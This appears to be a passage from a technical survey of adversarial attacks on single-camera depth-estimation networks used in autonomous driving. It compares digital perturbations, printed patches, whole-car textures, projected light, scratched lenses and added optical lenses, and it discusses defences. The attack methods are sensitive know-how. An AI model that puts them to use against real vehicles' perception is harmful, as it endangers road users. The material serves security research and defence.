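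Wong's group first considered adapting Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG), an attack on networks that label each pixel as road, car, sky and so on. DAG pushes the output away from the original answer and pulls it towards the attacker's. This works well with labels because a pixel's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "road" raises the others. Distances have no fixed total, so the push can carry a prediction past the target with nothing to bring it back. Suppose the network places a surface at 20 m, the attacker wants 22 m, and the search minimises the distance to 22 minus the distance from 20. A prediction of 22 m scores 0 − 2 = −2, but a prediction of 30 m also scores 8 − 10 = −2. With squared differences the score keeps falling, from −4 at 22 m to −36 at 30 m. Wong's group therefore kept only the pull towards the target. In their tests, the adapted DAG had larger errors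 than this method at every bound.

For their rescaling attack, Wong and colleagues chose the version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs because it predicts depth in metres. The scale of the video-trained version's output is arbitrary until someone supplies a known length, so multiplying that output by 1.1 would not be an error.

All the reported errors are relative to the target, which is a multiple of the network's clean prediction, not of the true distance. If a car is 50 m away and Monodepth2 places it at 45 m, the target in the test with α = 0.10 is 49.5 m. An attack that reaches this target counts as a complete success, although it has almost corrected the distance. Monodepth2's clean distances on KITTI are off by about 11% on average, so errors like this are common. The results therefore measure how well an attacker can control the network's output. The error from the true distance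 also depends on how wrong the clean prediction was.

### Rescaling the street

An attack that had no effect would still have a measurable error, because the clean prediction differs from the target by |α|/(1 + α). The table compares that baseline error with the errors the study reports for the largest bound, ξ = 0.02.

| Change in all distances | Error if the attack had no effect (farther / closer) | Error after the attack |
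|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% / 5.3% | below about 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% / 11.1% | below about 0.5% |
| 30% | 23.1% / 42.9% | about 1% |
| 45% | 31.0% / 81.8% | below 2% |

The attacker can thus choose almost any scale for the scene, at least up to a factor of 1.3. The car in the braking example hit the lorry at 35 km/h with that factor, even though it kept adjusting its brakes. For a 45% change in scale, the average error is still small, but Wong and colleagues found much more variation around it and concluded that the attack no longer rescales the scene consistently. Consistency matters as much as the average for a moving car, because a factor that changes between frames creates false speeds. The study optimised each picture separately, so it is still unknown how steady the factor would be in video.

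Smaller bounds on the pixel changes limit how much the attack can rescale the scene. With ξ = 0.01, the attack rescaled the scene by 30% with an error below 5%. The limit was about 20% with ξ = 0.005 and about 15% with ξ = 0.002. Beyond these limits, the error grew by about 4 percentage points for every 5 points of additional targeted scaling, so most of the additional change did not appear.

The smallest bound, 0.002, is about half of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture, so saving the altered picture as a normal image file would round most of the perturbation away. This makes the bound less realistic, except for an attacker who can directly change the numbers that the network receives. Perturbations of this size still brought the predictions to within about 1% of the ±5% targets and 3% of the ±10% targets.

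For large changes in scale, moving the scene farther away was generally easier than bringing it closer. Percentages exaggerate the difference, because moving a scene 45% farther multiplies its depth by 1.45, while moving it 45% closer divides its depth by 1.82. Reversing a 45% increase in depth takes a 31% decrease.

Most of the perturbation lay along the outlines of objects and on the road. Wong and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks rely heavily on edges to estimate scale. This interpretation fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that such networks use the edge where an object meets the ground. However, the position of a perturbation shows only which pixels the attack used.

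### Mirrored streets and missing people

For the structural attacks, the study used the same loss and search with different targets. The simplest is the horizontal flip, where the target is the clean depth map mirrored left to right, but the image is not flipped. With ξ = 0.02, the attack could make the network miss a white wall on one side of the street and predict another on the opposite side.

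Attempts to turn the depth map upside down mostly failed. At the same bound, an error of about 15% remained, and even the successful examples contained ripples. In the failed examples, parts of the cars and the road stayed in the lower half of the depth map.

Wong and colleagues also targeted the depth map of an entirely different picture. In their examples, a car disappears and trees replace a road sign; walls and vegetation appear beside an open street; and a city street with vehicles becomes an empty road.

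To remove one object, they deleted its depth from the clean prediction and filled the hole by interpolating between the depths along its outline. This worked on cyclists, pedestrians, cars and a truck, though in one picture it removed some pedestrians and left another. They also moved objects sideways by about 8% of the picture, which put a cyclist in front of the car and a truck in the wrong lane, and lifted vehicles by about 42%, which made them appear to fly. They called the attacks on categories and single objects stereopagnosia, and reused the word as the title of their study of stereo networks. For removing and moving objects, they showed selected examples but gave no success rate.

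The study also gives the average size of the perturbation at ξ = 0.02:

| Target | Average perturbation |
|---|---|
| 5% closer | 0.0124 |
| 5% farther | 0.0126 |
| 10% closer | 0.0160 |
| 10% farther | 0.0161 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.0326 |
| Depth map of another scene | 0.0348 |

By this measure, a flip takes twice as much pixel change as a 10% rescaling, but the paper does not define the average. The last two values exceed 0.02, the most that any pixel value may change, so they cannot be averages over single colour values. They may be sums over red, green and blue, in which case the maximum would be 0.06.

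Smaller perturbations might have done nearly as well, although Wong and colleagues describe these amounts as what each attack requires. Their loss has no penalty for a larger perturbation, so the search uses as much of the bound as helps to lower the depth error. The errors that remain at a fixed bound are better evidence. At ξ = 0.02, less than 0.5% error remains after a rescaling by 10%, compared with 15% after a vertical flip.

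### Rescaling only the cars, or only the people

One attack has features of both kinds. It multiplies the predicted depth of everything in one category, such as vehicles or people, by 1 + α and leaves the rest of the clean prediction unchanged. Like the single rescaled car earlier, it counts as a structural attack because the objects no longer fit the street around them.

The measured difficulty agrees with the definition. For vehicles and vegetation, the errors were about 0.5% for a change of 5% and 1% for a change of 10%. For people and traffic signs, they were about 3% and 6%. Errors for buildings and road surfaces were in between. If the figures for people and signs are errors on those objects themselves, the attack achieved less than half of the intended change, because the errors would have been about 5% and 10% without any attack.

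This may be partly because people and signs are small in most street pictures. Wong and colleagues suspect instead that the networks estimate each object's depth from its surroundings, so that changing one part of the depth map disturbs the others.

They tested the role of the surroundings by limiting which pixels they could change to remove an object. When they changed only pixels inside the object's outline, a cyclist vanished completely, but other objects lost only their outer parts. When they changed only pixels outside the outline, parts of the object still vanished. An altered billboard might therefore affect the predicted depth of a pedestrian next to it, but the experiment does not demonstrate this, because the perturbation could cover everything except the pedestrian.

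### Why rescaling was easier

The simplest explanation is that rescaling by 10% changes the output less than mirroring does. Rescaling moves a wall from 40 m to 44 m, whereas mirroring the depth map can put that wall where a car stood 10 m away. A fair comparison of perturbation sizes would match a flip with a rescaling that changes the depths by the same average factor, which the study doesn't do.

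The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, though. Scaling one category changes less of the depth map than scaling everything by the same percentage, yet the error is larger. The attack also came within 2% of its target when making a large change, bringing the entire scene 45% closer.

A second explanation is that the networks have learned how streets are usually laid out, which makes it hard for an attack to produce a depth map that contradicts this layout. Unlike rescaling, turning a street's depth map upside down contradicts the layout everywhere. As described earlier, Monodepth2 places near surfaces in the lower half of even an unattacked picture that is upside down.

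Wong and colleagues found further support indoors when they attacked VNL, a network trained on rooms with measured depths, using 20 pictures and 1,000 rounds for each. Flipping the scene vertically was easier than flipping it horizontally. Rooms vary more than streets, so VNL may have learned less about what belongs at the bottom of a picture.

The indoor result fits the first explanation just as well. Turning a street upside down swaps road a few metres away with distant buildings and sky, while flipping it horizontally often changes much less because its left and right sides are similar. The left and right sides of most rooms differ, and the study gives this as the reason the horizontal flip was harder indoors. The test on upside-down pictures is therefore stronger evidence of a learned layout than the difference between rooms and streets.

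*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) examined three newer models, DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, which reconstruct scenes from several pictures. All three appear to match points between the pictures, but they still depend strongly on expectations learned in training, which can cause them to hallucinate. The paper did not compare attacks that rescale a scene with attacks that change its structure.

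A third explanation, which the removal experiments support, is that depth estimates depend on distant context. If a pedestrian's estimated depth depends partly on the road and the buildings, an attacker has to change it without changing the depth of everything else estimated from the same evidence. A rescaling attack avoids this problem because it changes all the depths together.

For a small perturbation v, the depth map changes by approximately Jv, where J is the table of derivatives of each depth with respect to each pixel value. To rescale the scene by a fraction α, v must satisfy Jv ≈ α × clean prediction. If such a v exists, −v should produce the opposite rescaling. When Wong and colleagues added together the perturbations for 10% farther and 10% closer, the two nearly cancelled, and the depth map returned almost to the original. Their example suggests that, for a given picture, adding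 or subtracting one pattern of pixel changes adjusts the overall scale. But multiplying the perturbation for a horizontal flip by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 also turned the scene gradually, so having such a pattern doesn't by itself explain why rescaling is easier.

The results support the claim that the kind of change matters as well as its size. How much each of the three explanations contributes is still unknown.

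### From 20 m to 80 m

The same year, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pushed the predicted depth of individual objects much farther in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*. They aimed for a prediction of 100 m at every pixel of a chosen car, pedestrian or rider, and the true depth everywhere else. They chose objects less than 50 m away and attacked four networks with different image feature extractors, all trained on KITTI's laser distances. The table gives the average predicted depth of these objects in metres. "One step" is the fast gradient sign method, and "repeated steps" is a version of it that carries momentum over from earlier steps.

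| Network | No attack | One step | Repeated steps | Best attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21 m | 24 m | 72 m | 25 m |
| VGG-16 | 21 m | 25 m | 76 m | 27 m |
| ResNet-50 | 21 m | 25 m | 80 m | 36 m |
| ResNet-101 | 21 m | 31 m | 57 m | 26 m |

Their headline figure, from 20 m to 80 m, comes from ResNet-50 and is an average over many cars, pedestrians and riders. They could also shift the average depth of a single black car from 11.4 m to anywhere between 4.4 m and 80.8 m, while a pole in the same picture kept its shape.

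These shifts are far larger than the 10% that Wong's group applied to categories, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues limited pixel changes to 16, which makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 255. That is 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times Wong's largest bound. The object's average depth doesn't show how much the rest of the depth map changed, and Zhang and colleagues rely on examples for that. Their results show that a structural attack can be drastic, but not that it is as precise as rescaling.

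They also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any picture without calculating anything on the road. The most effective ones roughly doubled the networks' typical error. For three of the networks, it rose from 4.2–4.4 m to 8.6–9.8 m. This loss rewarded any error, so the attacker could not choose whether to rescale the scene or rearrange it.

### What the reviewers objected to

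Wong, Cicek and Soatto published their study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. The four reviewers accepted that the attacks worked but doubted how much could be concluded from them.

One reviewer asked what practical purpose an attack on a single frame could serve. The attack takes 12 seconds per frame, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves only 0.1 seconds for each. A car at 90 km/h travels 300 m in 12 seconds. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their final paper that the perturbations "cannot cause harm outside of the academic setting" because they take too long to compute and do not transfer.

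Computing time has since become less of an obstacle. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the perturbations. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card, but the trained network then needed only a single pass of 50 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the number of pictures. Iterative methods like those used in 2020 took 25 to 200 seconds on the same task. The attacker still needs a way to change the pixels inside the car, which is why *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the attacks by Wong's and Zhang's groups as confined to the digital world.

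Another objection was that the submitted version tested transfer only between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which are closely related. The final paper adds PackNet, which has a different architecture. Perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and either of the other two networks. Even between Monodepth and Monodepth2, they transferred poorly, and transfer got worse as the bound grew, perhaps because larger perturbations fit the details of one network more closely.

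That protects a car only if the attacker doesn't know which networks it might use. A single perturbation optimised against Monodepth and Monodepth2 together rescaled both networks' predictions as effectively as separate perturbations did. Adding the two separate perturbations together also affected both networks, almost fully at ξ = 0.002 and less at larger bounds.

A third reviewer wrote that the paper claimed too much for a study of essentially one model, but raised the rating after the authors explained that their claims did not cover every depth network. Results on Monodepth, PackNet and VNL broaden the evidence somewhat, but the evidence for structural attacks on individual objects comes mainly from Monodepth2.

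The reviewers also asked for errors in metres, since the authors had chosen the network for its metric output. The final paper instead breaks down the relative error by distance in 5 m ranges and shows that most of it occurs around 10 m. This is only a partial answer for driving, because the error is still measured against the network's own prediction.

Wong and colleagues answered the doubt about visibility more fully by showing 28 people 40 pairs of pictures and asking whether the pictures in each pair were the same. In 20 of the pairs, one picture contained a perturbation with ξ = 0.02, and participants found one of these 20 on average. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) records that all the reviewers recommended acceptance after the reply.

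### Blurring the picture and retraining the network

The study tested two defences against rescaling. The first was to blur the altered pictures before passing them to Monodepth2. With ξ = 0.02, blurring raised the error relative to the ±10% targets from 0.5% to about 3%. If the whole 3% is a shortfall in scale, the attack still moved the scene by about 7% instead of 10%. Without blurring, the attacker gets the same result with a ξ ten times smaller, so a stronger perturbation can offset the blurring.

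The second defence was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Wong and colleagues computed rescaling perturbations for the roughly 22,600 image pairs of the KITTI training set, then trained Monodepth2 to give the same depth with and without them. After this training, the error relative to the ±10% targets was about 7% for ξ = 0.002 and 5% for ξ = 0.02, so by the same calculation the attacks still shifted the scene by about 2 to 4% and 5%, respectively. Retraining worked about as well as blurring against small perturbations and clearly better against large ones.

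A 10% distance error is still dangerous when halved. In the steady-braking example, overestimating distances by 5% leads to an impact at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h).

The training took only four hours, which is far too short to recompute the perturbations as the network changed, because each attack takes 12 seconds. Monodepth2 must therefore have learned from a fixed set. Recomputing them throughout training might have made it more robust, but would have required much more computation. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) later hardened Monodepth2 against altered objects, a structural threat, and reported good protection even against attacks computed on other versions of the network.

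### No rescaling test on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the rescaling experiment on a current metric model such as Depth Pro, UniDepthV2 or MoGe-3. The attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have other goals.

The fast attack by Song and colleagues comes closest to rescaling a whole scene. It targets VGGT, a model that estimates depth, camera positions and a cloud of three-dimensional points from one or more pictures. The attack minimises the average distance of the points from the origin, which pulls the entire scene towards a single point. This resembles rescaling by a factor close to zero, but the loss does not require the scene to keep its proportions, and the attacker cannot choose the factor. Song and colleagues measured success by how far the attacked points lay from the clean ones, but not in metres. The depth maps and camera positions also got worse, although the loss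 used only the points.

*BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) rescales predicted depth by a chosen factor, but for one object at a time. Zhang, Zhou and Yin altered a digital 3D model of a car so that the logarithm of its predicted depth rose or fell by a set amount, which multiplies the depth by a fixed factor. For a requested change of 0.10 in the logarithm, they measured 0.102 in one direction and 0.108 in the other, or a little over 10% in distance. They used the depth networks Monodepth2, DPT and the first Depth Anything. The attack is a more recent counterpart of rescaling one category, and it confirms that an attacker can control the size of the error as well as its direction.

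Other tests maximise the total error. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports an attack that raised the root-mean-square error on indoor scenes from 0.49 to 2.60 for a depth estimator based on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The bound on pixel changes was 8/255, or 0.031. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) maximised the difference from the true depth under the same bound. Neither score distinguishes a wrong scale from a wrong structure. Recent attacks concentrate on parts of the scene, using scratched lenses (*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, 2026), projected light (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, 2025) and poisoned training data (*BadDepth*, 2025).

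Small pixel changes could plausibly rescale the depth predictions of current models too, given that most of the ordinary failures that Jiang and colleagues counted were errors of scale. But scale isn't necessarily easy to change with a small perturbation just because it is hard to infer from a picture, since a network could give the same wrong scale very consistently.

Some models, such as MoGe-2, predict the shape of the scene and its metric scale separately, which may make them easier to rescale. An attacker who could change only the scale output would multiply every distance by the same factor and leave the shape intact, without having to coordinate depth changes across thousands of pixels. Changing one output without the other is untested, and it may be difficult because both depend on the same image and largely on the same network.

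## Attacks on single-camera depth with objects, light and lenses

An attacker who cannot digitally edit a car's camera images has to change what the camera sees, by altering either something in the street or the camera's optics. An altered vehicle fills only part of the image, so it should produce an error of structure. A lens in front of the camera magnifies everything seen through it and could in principle change every estimated distance by the same factor. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on Monodepth2 and other networks of its generation.

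### Printed patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene. Because the patch is visible, the attacker doesn't have to keep the pixel changes small. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, used such patches in what they believe was the first physical attack on depth estimation. They computed some patterns to make a network output a depth of 3 m wherever the patch appeared, and others to make it output 150 m.

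A network by Guo and colleagues gave roughly the intended depths, and the printed 150 m patch still worked at a tilt of 15 degrees. A more complex network by Lee and colleagues was harder to fool: the 150 m patch had almost no effect near the bottom of the picture but worked better near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues attribute this to the close link between that network's depth estimates and vertical position in the picture. Van Dijk and de Croon had found the same link in other driving networks. The study shows its results as depth maps, without errors in metres. In these maps, the error stays in and around the patch.

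Two years later, Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, tried to change the predicted depth of a whole object with a small patch that looks like dirt or rust. They pasted cars, traffic barriers and pedestrians into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m from the camera, and compared each network's predictions with and without the patch. The patch covered a ninth of the car's rear, about a sixth of the barrier and about a third of the pedestrian. The table gives the average change in predicted depth over all the object's pixels.

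| Network | Car | Traffic barrier | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.8 m | 8.3 m | 14.1 m |
| DepthHints | 15.2 m | 4.5 m | 13.2 m |
| Manydepth | 6.3 m | 3.6 m | 10.2 m |

The study's main figure of more than 6 m is for cars, and barriers fell short of it on two of the three networks. The result for cars also depended heavily on where the patch was. On Monodepth2, patches of the same size changed the car's estimated depth by 3.2 to 16.8 m.

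The car's depth changed by 16.8 m on average, but the change was uneven. It was at least 10 m for 65% of the car's pixels and less for the rest, so the car lost its shape in the depth map instead of moving in one piece from 7 m to about 24 m. This also affected object detection. PointPillars, which detects objects in clouds of three-dimensional points, found the unaltered car in all 100 scenes. With the patch, it missed the car in at least 93 of them, whichever network had supplied the depths.

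Cheng and colleagues then put a patch on a real car and filmed it on three drives. The average depth error rose from 0.64 m to 7.77 m, and PointPillars' detection rate fell from 90.7% to 5.2%. The drives with the patch lasted just over four minutes and produced 1,278 images, with shadows, turns and changing light. The effect therefore lasts while both vehicles move, which would be much harder for a tracker to smooth over than a few bad frames. However, it weakens with distance. In the pasted scenes, the error was largest close up and stayed above 3 m from 7 m out to 35 m, where 3 m is less than 9% of the distance.

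### A texture over the whole car

A patch on the rear of a car works only from behind. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered the whole vehicle with a repeating pattern, an attack they call 3D²Fool. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with cameras 3 to 15 m away on all sides of the car. The columns in metres give the average depth error on the car.

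| Network | Unaltered car | Random colours | 3D²Fool | Share of the car off by more than 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 m | 3.07 m | 12.75 m | 50% |
| DepthHints | 1.12 m | 2.83 m | 10.31 m | 41% |
| Manydepth | 0.82 m | 1.09 m | 6.78 m | 25% |
| Robustdepth | 0.13 m | 0.24 m | 2.24 m | 3% |

In the same simulation, the patterns of Cheng's and Yamanaka's groups produced errors of 5.62 and 6.14 m, respectively, on Monodepth2. This comparison favours 3D²Fool, because Zheng and colleagues stretched patterns meant for flat patches over curved bodywork. Still, 3D²Fool worked from many directions and in simulated rain and sun, where the error it caused was less than 4% lower than in cloudy weather. The error reached 15.07 m on buses and 8.37 m on pedestrians.

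The physical test used a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla. In 300 phone pictures, the pattern produced average errors of 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors, compared with 1.05 m and 1.22 m for the plain model car. These cannot be errors in the actual distance to the model car, because the network returned distances suited to a real car. Under scale ambiguity, a model 40 cm away looks like a full-sized car 9.6 m away. The test shows that the printed pattern still works when photographed, but not what it would do on a full-sized car in traffic.

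The attacks by Cheng's and Zheng's groups can only make objects seem farther away, and the attacker doesn't choose by how much. Both search for a pattern that pushes the inverse depth 1/Z towards zero, which means an infinite distance. BiTAA, the 2025 attack on both detection and depth, can make a car seem nearer or farther by a requested 10%, but so far only on a digital model of a car, and paint on a real one would be harder to control.

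### Road markings and projected light

Some attacks leave the object unaltered and change the visual cues around it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes two from 2024. π-Jack uses a patch to falsify the perspective cues from which a network infers distance, and the patch also misleads 3D object detection. AdvRM puts a pattern on the road that looks like an ordinary marking, exploiting the networks' heavy reliance on the road region.

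AdvRM fits the earlier finding that driving networks locate an obstacle by the point where it meets the road. If a marking caused a network on the KITTI car to place that point 60 pixels below the horizon instead of 119, the flat-road formula would give a distance of about 20 m instead of 10 m. Only objects near the marking would get a false distance, so this is again an error of structure. However, the attacker wouldn't need to touch any vehicle.

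Projected light can also make an object disappear from the estimated depth without anyone touching it. Kusakabe and colleagues built a one-twelfth-scale indoor scene and projected coloured patterns onto a locker, a stove and a sofa. They wanted the network to return the depth of the scene without the object. They scored the result with a presence rate, which is 1 if the object keeps its full difference in depth from the background and 0 if it vanishes.

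For Depth Anything V2 Small, the most recent model Kusakabe and colleagues tested, the presence rate fell to 0.312. In its depth estimate, most of the locker merged with the wall, and only the edges stayed in front. Finding the pattern took up to 1,700 rounds of 32 trials, or about 54,000 patterns, each projected, photographed and run through the network. Patterns computed in a simulator worked less well in the real room. A projector can only add light, and they acknowledge that the pattern is easy to see. The experiment doesn't show that such an attack would work on a moving car in daylight.

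### Scratches on the camera

An attacker can also alter the camera and still affect only one object. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, by He, Zhuang and colleagues, studies small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. The scratches do little until a bright, compact light shines on them and they scatter it into a streak across the picture. If the light comes from another car's headlights, or from sunlight reflected off its bodywork, the streak appears near that car and moves with it.

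They simulated the streaks on 892 pictures from nuScenes and tested Monodepth2 and two later networks. The same scratches had to work for a whole sequence of 3 to 20 pictures, because an attacker can't adjust them while the car drives. The streaks reduced the estimated distance to the target vehicle by up to 32% of the true distance, or increased it by up to 36%. For a car 50 m ahead that the network had placed correctly, the estimate would change to 34 or 68 m.

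*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* also reports experiments with real scratched covers, in which a camera filmed a white SUV beside a car park. A second camera with a clean cover recorded the same scene. There was no laser scanner, so the network's depth estimates from this second camera served as the reference. The depth errors were clearly larger than the normal fluctuation between frames, but they measure how much the scratches changed the network's output rather than its error relative to the true distance.

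The attack needs a suitable light in the right part of the picture. Although He and colleagues chose the scratches for a particular arrangement of camera and target, they report that the effect carries over to other roads and vehicles if the target appears in about the same place.

### What an extra lens does to distance

The best candidate for a physical rescaling attack is an extra lens that covers the camera's whole view. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, put ordinary lenses a few centimetres in front of a camera. A concave lens, which is thinner in the middle, shrinks the picture and should make the scene seem farther away, while a convex lens magnifies it and should make the scene seem closer.

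The size of the effect follows from tracing one ray. Let F be the focal length of the added lens, taken as positive for both kinds, and q the gap between it and the camera. A ray from a distant object at a small angle θ to the viewing axis, which goes on to pass through the centre of the camera lens, leaves the concave lens at the angle θ/(1 + q/F). The picture is therefore magnified by

m = 1/(1 + q/F) for a concave lens,
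m = 1/(1 − q/F) for a convex lens with q smaller than F.

If the network treats the change in size as a change in distance, it estimates a depth of Z/m. A concave lens with F = 20 cm and q = 4 cm gives m = 1/1.2. This would multiply every distance in the depth map by 1.2, so a car 10 m away would appear to be 12 m away.

However, the lens distorts the shape of the reconstructed three-dimensional scene. It multiplies a point's position u in the picture by m, and the network multiplies the point's depth Z by 1/m. Software that still uses the old focal length f therefore computes the same sideways position, uZ/f, as it would without the lens. The street is stretched in depth, the reverse of the squashing in the zoom test. The car 10 m away keeps its width of 1.8 m, but its length grows from 4.5 to 5.4 m. A pure rescaling by 1.2 would also make a 1.8 m gap look 2.16 m wide, so the lens is less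 misleading for steering. The two are equally dangerous for braking, because the stopping distance depends only on Z.

The lens also has to be well centred to multiply all depths by the same factor. If the lens with F = 20 cm sits 2 mm too high or too low, it tilts the view by about half a degree as well as shrinking it, which shifts the picture by 6 pixels on the KITTI camera. Depending on the direction of the shift, a network that assumed a fixed horizon would then place an obstacle 50 m away at 46 or 86 m instead of the intended 60 m, but one 10 m away at 11.3 or 12.8 m instead of 12 m. Van Dijk and de Croon found that real networks correct for part of a tilt, so the actual spread would be smaller.

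### Predicted and measured distances

Zhou and colleagues first simulated the lens by cropping and enlarging pictures. Monodepth2 had placed one car at 21.1 m. Cropping the picture to 0.8 of its original size should reduce that estimate to 16.9 m, and Monodepth2 returned 16.4 m. Cropping to 0.6 should reduce it to 12.6 m, and Monodepth2 returned 14.0 m. Z/m is therefore a fair approximation of the network's estimate when the whole picture is enlarged.

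The rule that magnification by m changes the estimated distance from Z to Z/m fails when only part of the picture shrinks. Reducing a circular area around a car to 0.6 of its size should have moved the car from 14.0 to 23.3 m, but Monodepth2 returned 14.8 m. The earlier pasting experiments suggest that these networks do not return a much larger distance for a car that shrinks if its wheels stay in nearly the same position. Enlarging the area around another car by a factor of three worked better. The car's estimated distance fell from 24.7 to 11.4 m, although Z/m would have been 8.2 m. Zhou and colleagues describe this last change as a distortion of more than 100% because they calculated it from disparity, but the distance changed by 54%.

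The physical tests used the roof camera of a Chevrolet Bolt and an iPhone, with a car at 6, 9 or 12 m. A lens covered the whole view only on the phone at a gap of 2 cm. The table shows those cases and two others in which the lens covered part of the phone's view. Each measured factor is the distance Monodepth2 estimated with the lens divided by the distance it estimated without one, calculated from the published readings.

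| Lens, F | Gap q | View covered | Factor from the ray formula | Factor predicted in the study | Measured at 6 m | Measured at 9 m | Measured at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, 20 cm | 2 cm | whole | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Concave, 30 cm | 2 cm | whole | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Concave, 50 cm | 2 cm | whole | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Convex, 20 cm | 2 cm | whole | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
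| Convex, 30 cm | 2 cm | whole | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Convex, 50 cm | 2 cm | whole | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Concave, 20 cm | 12 cm | part | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Concave, 30 cm | 12 cm | part | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

The two sets of predictions differ because the study's formula also subtracts the camera's focal length, which Zhou and colleagues took to be 26 mm. For a concave lens at a gap of 2 cm, the formula predicts slightly shorter distances, even though such a lens shrinks the picture.

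The measurements match neither formula when the lens covers the whole view. If a lens multiplied all distances by one factor, the three measured values in its row would be equal, but for the 20 cm convex lens they range from 0.66 to 0.90. At 9 and 12 m, all twelve whole-view readings, with both concave and convex lenses, were shorter than those without a lens. Magnification cannot explain this for the concave lenses. Differences between pictures in focus, lens position or scene could explain it, but the study gives only one reading for each combination, so the normal spread is unknown.

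The clearest success came from a concave lens that covered part of the view, 12 cm from the camera. With a focal length of 20 cm, it raised the phone's depth estimate for a car at 12 m from 12.7 to 16.7 m. The same lens at the same distance from the Bolt's camera gave factors of 0.79, 1.23 and 1.05 at the three car distances, so at 6 m the car seemed nearer instead of farther.

Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These are the average differences between the measured distance and the one the formula predicted, not the depth errors that the lenses caused, so a lower figure means a more accurate attack. The 11.48% is weak evidence of accuracy, because if Monodepth2 had ignored the concave lenses and returned its ordinary readings, the average difference from the predictions would have been about 12.7%. Only two of the six sets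 of readings were much closer to the predictions than the ordinary readings would have been. For the Bolt at 9 m the difference was 11.4% instead of 18.3%, and for the phone at 12 m it was 4.1% instead of 9.9%. The convex average leaves out the cases where the picture was so blurred that an object detector failed to detect the car.

*Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, a later version of the work, searched in simulation for the lens strength that changed a car's disparity most. The best convex lenses changed it by 30 to 44%, depending on the network, and concave lenses changed it by an average of 3 to 16%. This again suggests that a lens over part of the view can more easily make a car seem too near than too far. Overestimating the distance is the error that delays braking.

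The later version also includes a simulated crash into a fire engine in CARLA. The researchers edited the simulator's true depth map in the area behind the lens, so the crash shows how the simulated car responds to a wrong distance but doesn't show that a lens would make a network produce one.

Zhou and colleagues gave distances in metres only for Monodepth2, but the zoom test allows a rough prediction for newer models. Suppose a convex lens magnifies the whole view by 1.25 and the car is 20 m away. The exponents that Noor and Arifin measured imply that Depth Anything V2 Small would return about 16.2 m. Metric3D would return 16.3 m, because the software would still supply the focal length from before the attack. Depth Pro, which estimates the focal length from the picture, would return 18.7 m. These figures assume that each model was right without the lens, and they ignore blur.

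### What training can and cannot prevent

The simplest defences alter the picture before the network processes it. Cheng and colleagues tried five of these against their patch, including JPEG compression and added noise. With four of them, the patch still caused an error of more than 5 m. The fifth, median blur, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It weakened the attack but also made depth estimates for unaltered cars much less accurate.

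Training has been a better defence. The adversarial training of Monodepth2 mentioned earlier gave good protection against altered objects, including attacks computed on other versions of the network. Robustdepth, which was trained on pictures with simulated bad weather rather than on attacks, offers indirect support. 3D²Fool caused an average error of only 2.24 m on it, less than a fifth of the error on Monodepth2 but still 17 times Robustdepth's error on an unaltered car.

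Adversarial training against patches teaches a network to return the same depth with and without a strange pattern, but a clean lens over the whole view adds no pattern. The resulting picture could have come from another camera on the same street, so the network would have to learn to detect a change of focal length. Noor and Arifin's extra training for Depth Anything V2, which nearly removed the effect of zoom on KITTI, is closer to the defence needed. The training also made the model less accurate on ordinary KITTI pictures, and they did not test it with a lens attack.

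### How far physical attacks rescale a scene

The attacks differ in how much of the scene they change, the direction and duration of the change, and what the attacker needs access to.

| Attack | Part of the depth map | Direction | Evidence across pictures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, Yamanaka and colleagues | patch and its edges | nearer or farther | several positions and angles | the scene; the network's weights |
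| Patch on a car, Cheng and colleagues | most of the object | farther | about four minutes of driving | the other vehicle; the network's weights |
| Whole-car texture, Zheng and colleagues | up to about half of the car, on average | farther | all sides, several kinds of weather, in simulation | the other vehicle; the network's weights |
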